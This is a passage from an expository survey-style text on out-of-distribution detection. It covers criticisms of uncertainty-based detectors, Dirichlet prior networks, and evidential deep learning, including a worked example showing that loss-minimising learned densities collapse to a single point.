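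That mismatch is Li and colleagues' main criticism of uncertainty-based methods. They argue that these methods treat high uncertainty as if it were the same as being OOD, and that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty cannot remove the resulting errors. For example, the better a handwriting classifier recognises a typewritten 7, the more the posterior samples should agree, so improving the classifier makes this OOD input harder to detect. Li and colleagues find that density models have fundamental limits too.

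There is a partial reply for inputs that belong to no class. As the number of training digits grows, the samples should come to agree about digits, but they need not agree about shoes, because further digits may never settle what the function does there. D'Angelo and Henning make this point and wonder whether such uncertainty should still count as epistemic, since no amount of data from the task would reduce it. (*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects in its title the usual equation of epistemic with reducible uncertainty.) Whether or not it is called epistemic, a detector needs uncertainty that remains on shoes after it has vanished on digits. The thought experiment with two functions shows that it can vanish on both, so the reply gives reason to hope that samples will disagree about shoes but does not guarantee it.

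How serious each objection is also depends on the detector's purpose. Failing to flag a typewritten 7 may be harmless if the aim is to avoid wrong answers, since the network labels it correctly, but it matters if the aim is to find every input from another source. Mutual information is better suited to avoiding wrong answers, though it still misses any shoe that all the samples confidently classify as a 2.

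### Densities that a network learns to widen

A Dirichlet prior network does not depend on posterior samples, but to detect a new kind of input it has to predict a flat Dirichlet there, as it learned to do for the outliers in training. The loss does not require it to generalize this way, and how well it does so can vary widely. The network trained on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet outliers detected LSUN perfectly but CIFAR-10 barely better than chance.

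Critics also dispute whether the width of a learned density measures epistemic uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs et al., 2022) considers networks that learn a density over probability vectors from labels alone, by minimising the ordinary loss averaged over that density. The paper proves that the density with the lowest training loss is a single point, regardless of the number of examples.

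Suppose that 7 of 10 identical smudges have the label 1 and the other 3 have the label 7. The log loss is lowest for the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Any density that spreads over other vectors averages in higher losses, so the best density puts all its mass on (0.7, 0.3). The best density is the same for 700 labels of one kind and 300 of the other. A Bayesian who starts from a flat density on the two probabilities would have a standard deviation of 0.13 after 10 labels and 0.014 after 1,000. The learned density has a standard deviation of zero and a differential entropy of minus infinity in both cases, so it contains no information about how much data supported it.

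Practical methods avoid this collapse by adding a penalty or a target to the loss, so the width of the density depends on what the designer added. A prior network's loss has a different form from the one in the proof, and its flat target for outliers keeps their densities from collapsing. But the designer sets the target precision for a clear digit to 1,000 whether the training set has 100 digits or 60,000, so the width of a digit's density does not reflect the amount of evidence.

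Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that evidential deep learning methods can do well on practical tasks "despite their poor uncertainty quantification capabilities". *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also examines how well these methods quantify uncertainty, and notes that many researchers call them state of the art for tasks such as OOD detection.

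Training on suitable outliers can make the density wider for shoes than for digits, which is what a detector needs, without making the width a measure of ignorance. The criticism matters more when someone uses the width for another purpose, such as deciding whether to collect more data. It also removes one reason to expect the detector to work on new kinds of input, because a density whose width was set by training targets has no general tendency to widen where evidence is lacking.

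Shen and colleagues' remedy is to add uncertainty about the model itself, which they find improves both the uncertainty estimates and the results on practical tasks. The extra computation removes some of the advantage of a network that needs only one pass per input. If the added uncertainty comes from a distribution over the weights, how much it rises on unfamiliar inputs again depends on the prior over functions and the quality of the approximation.
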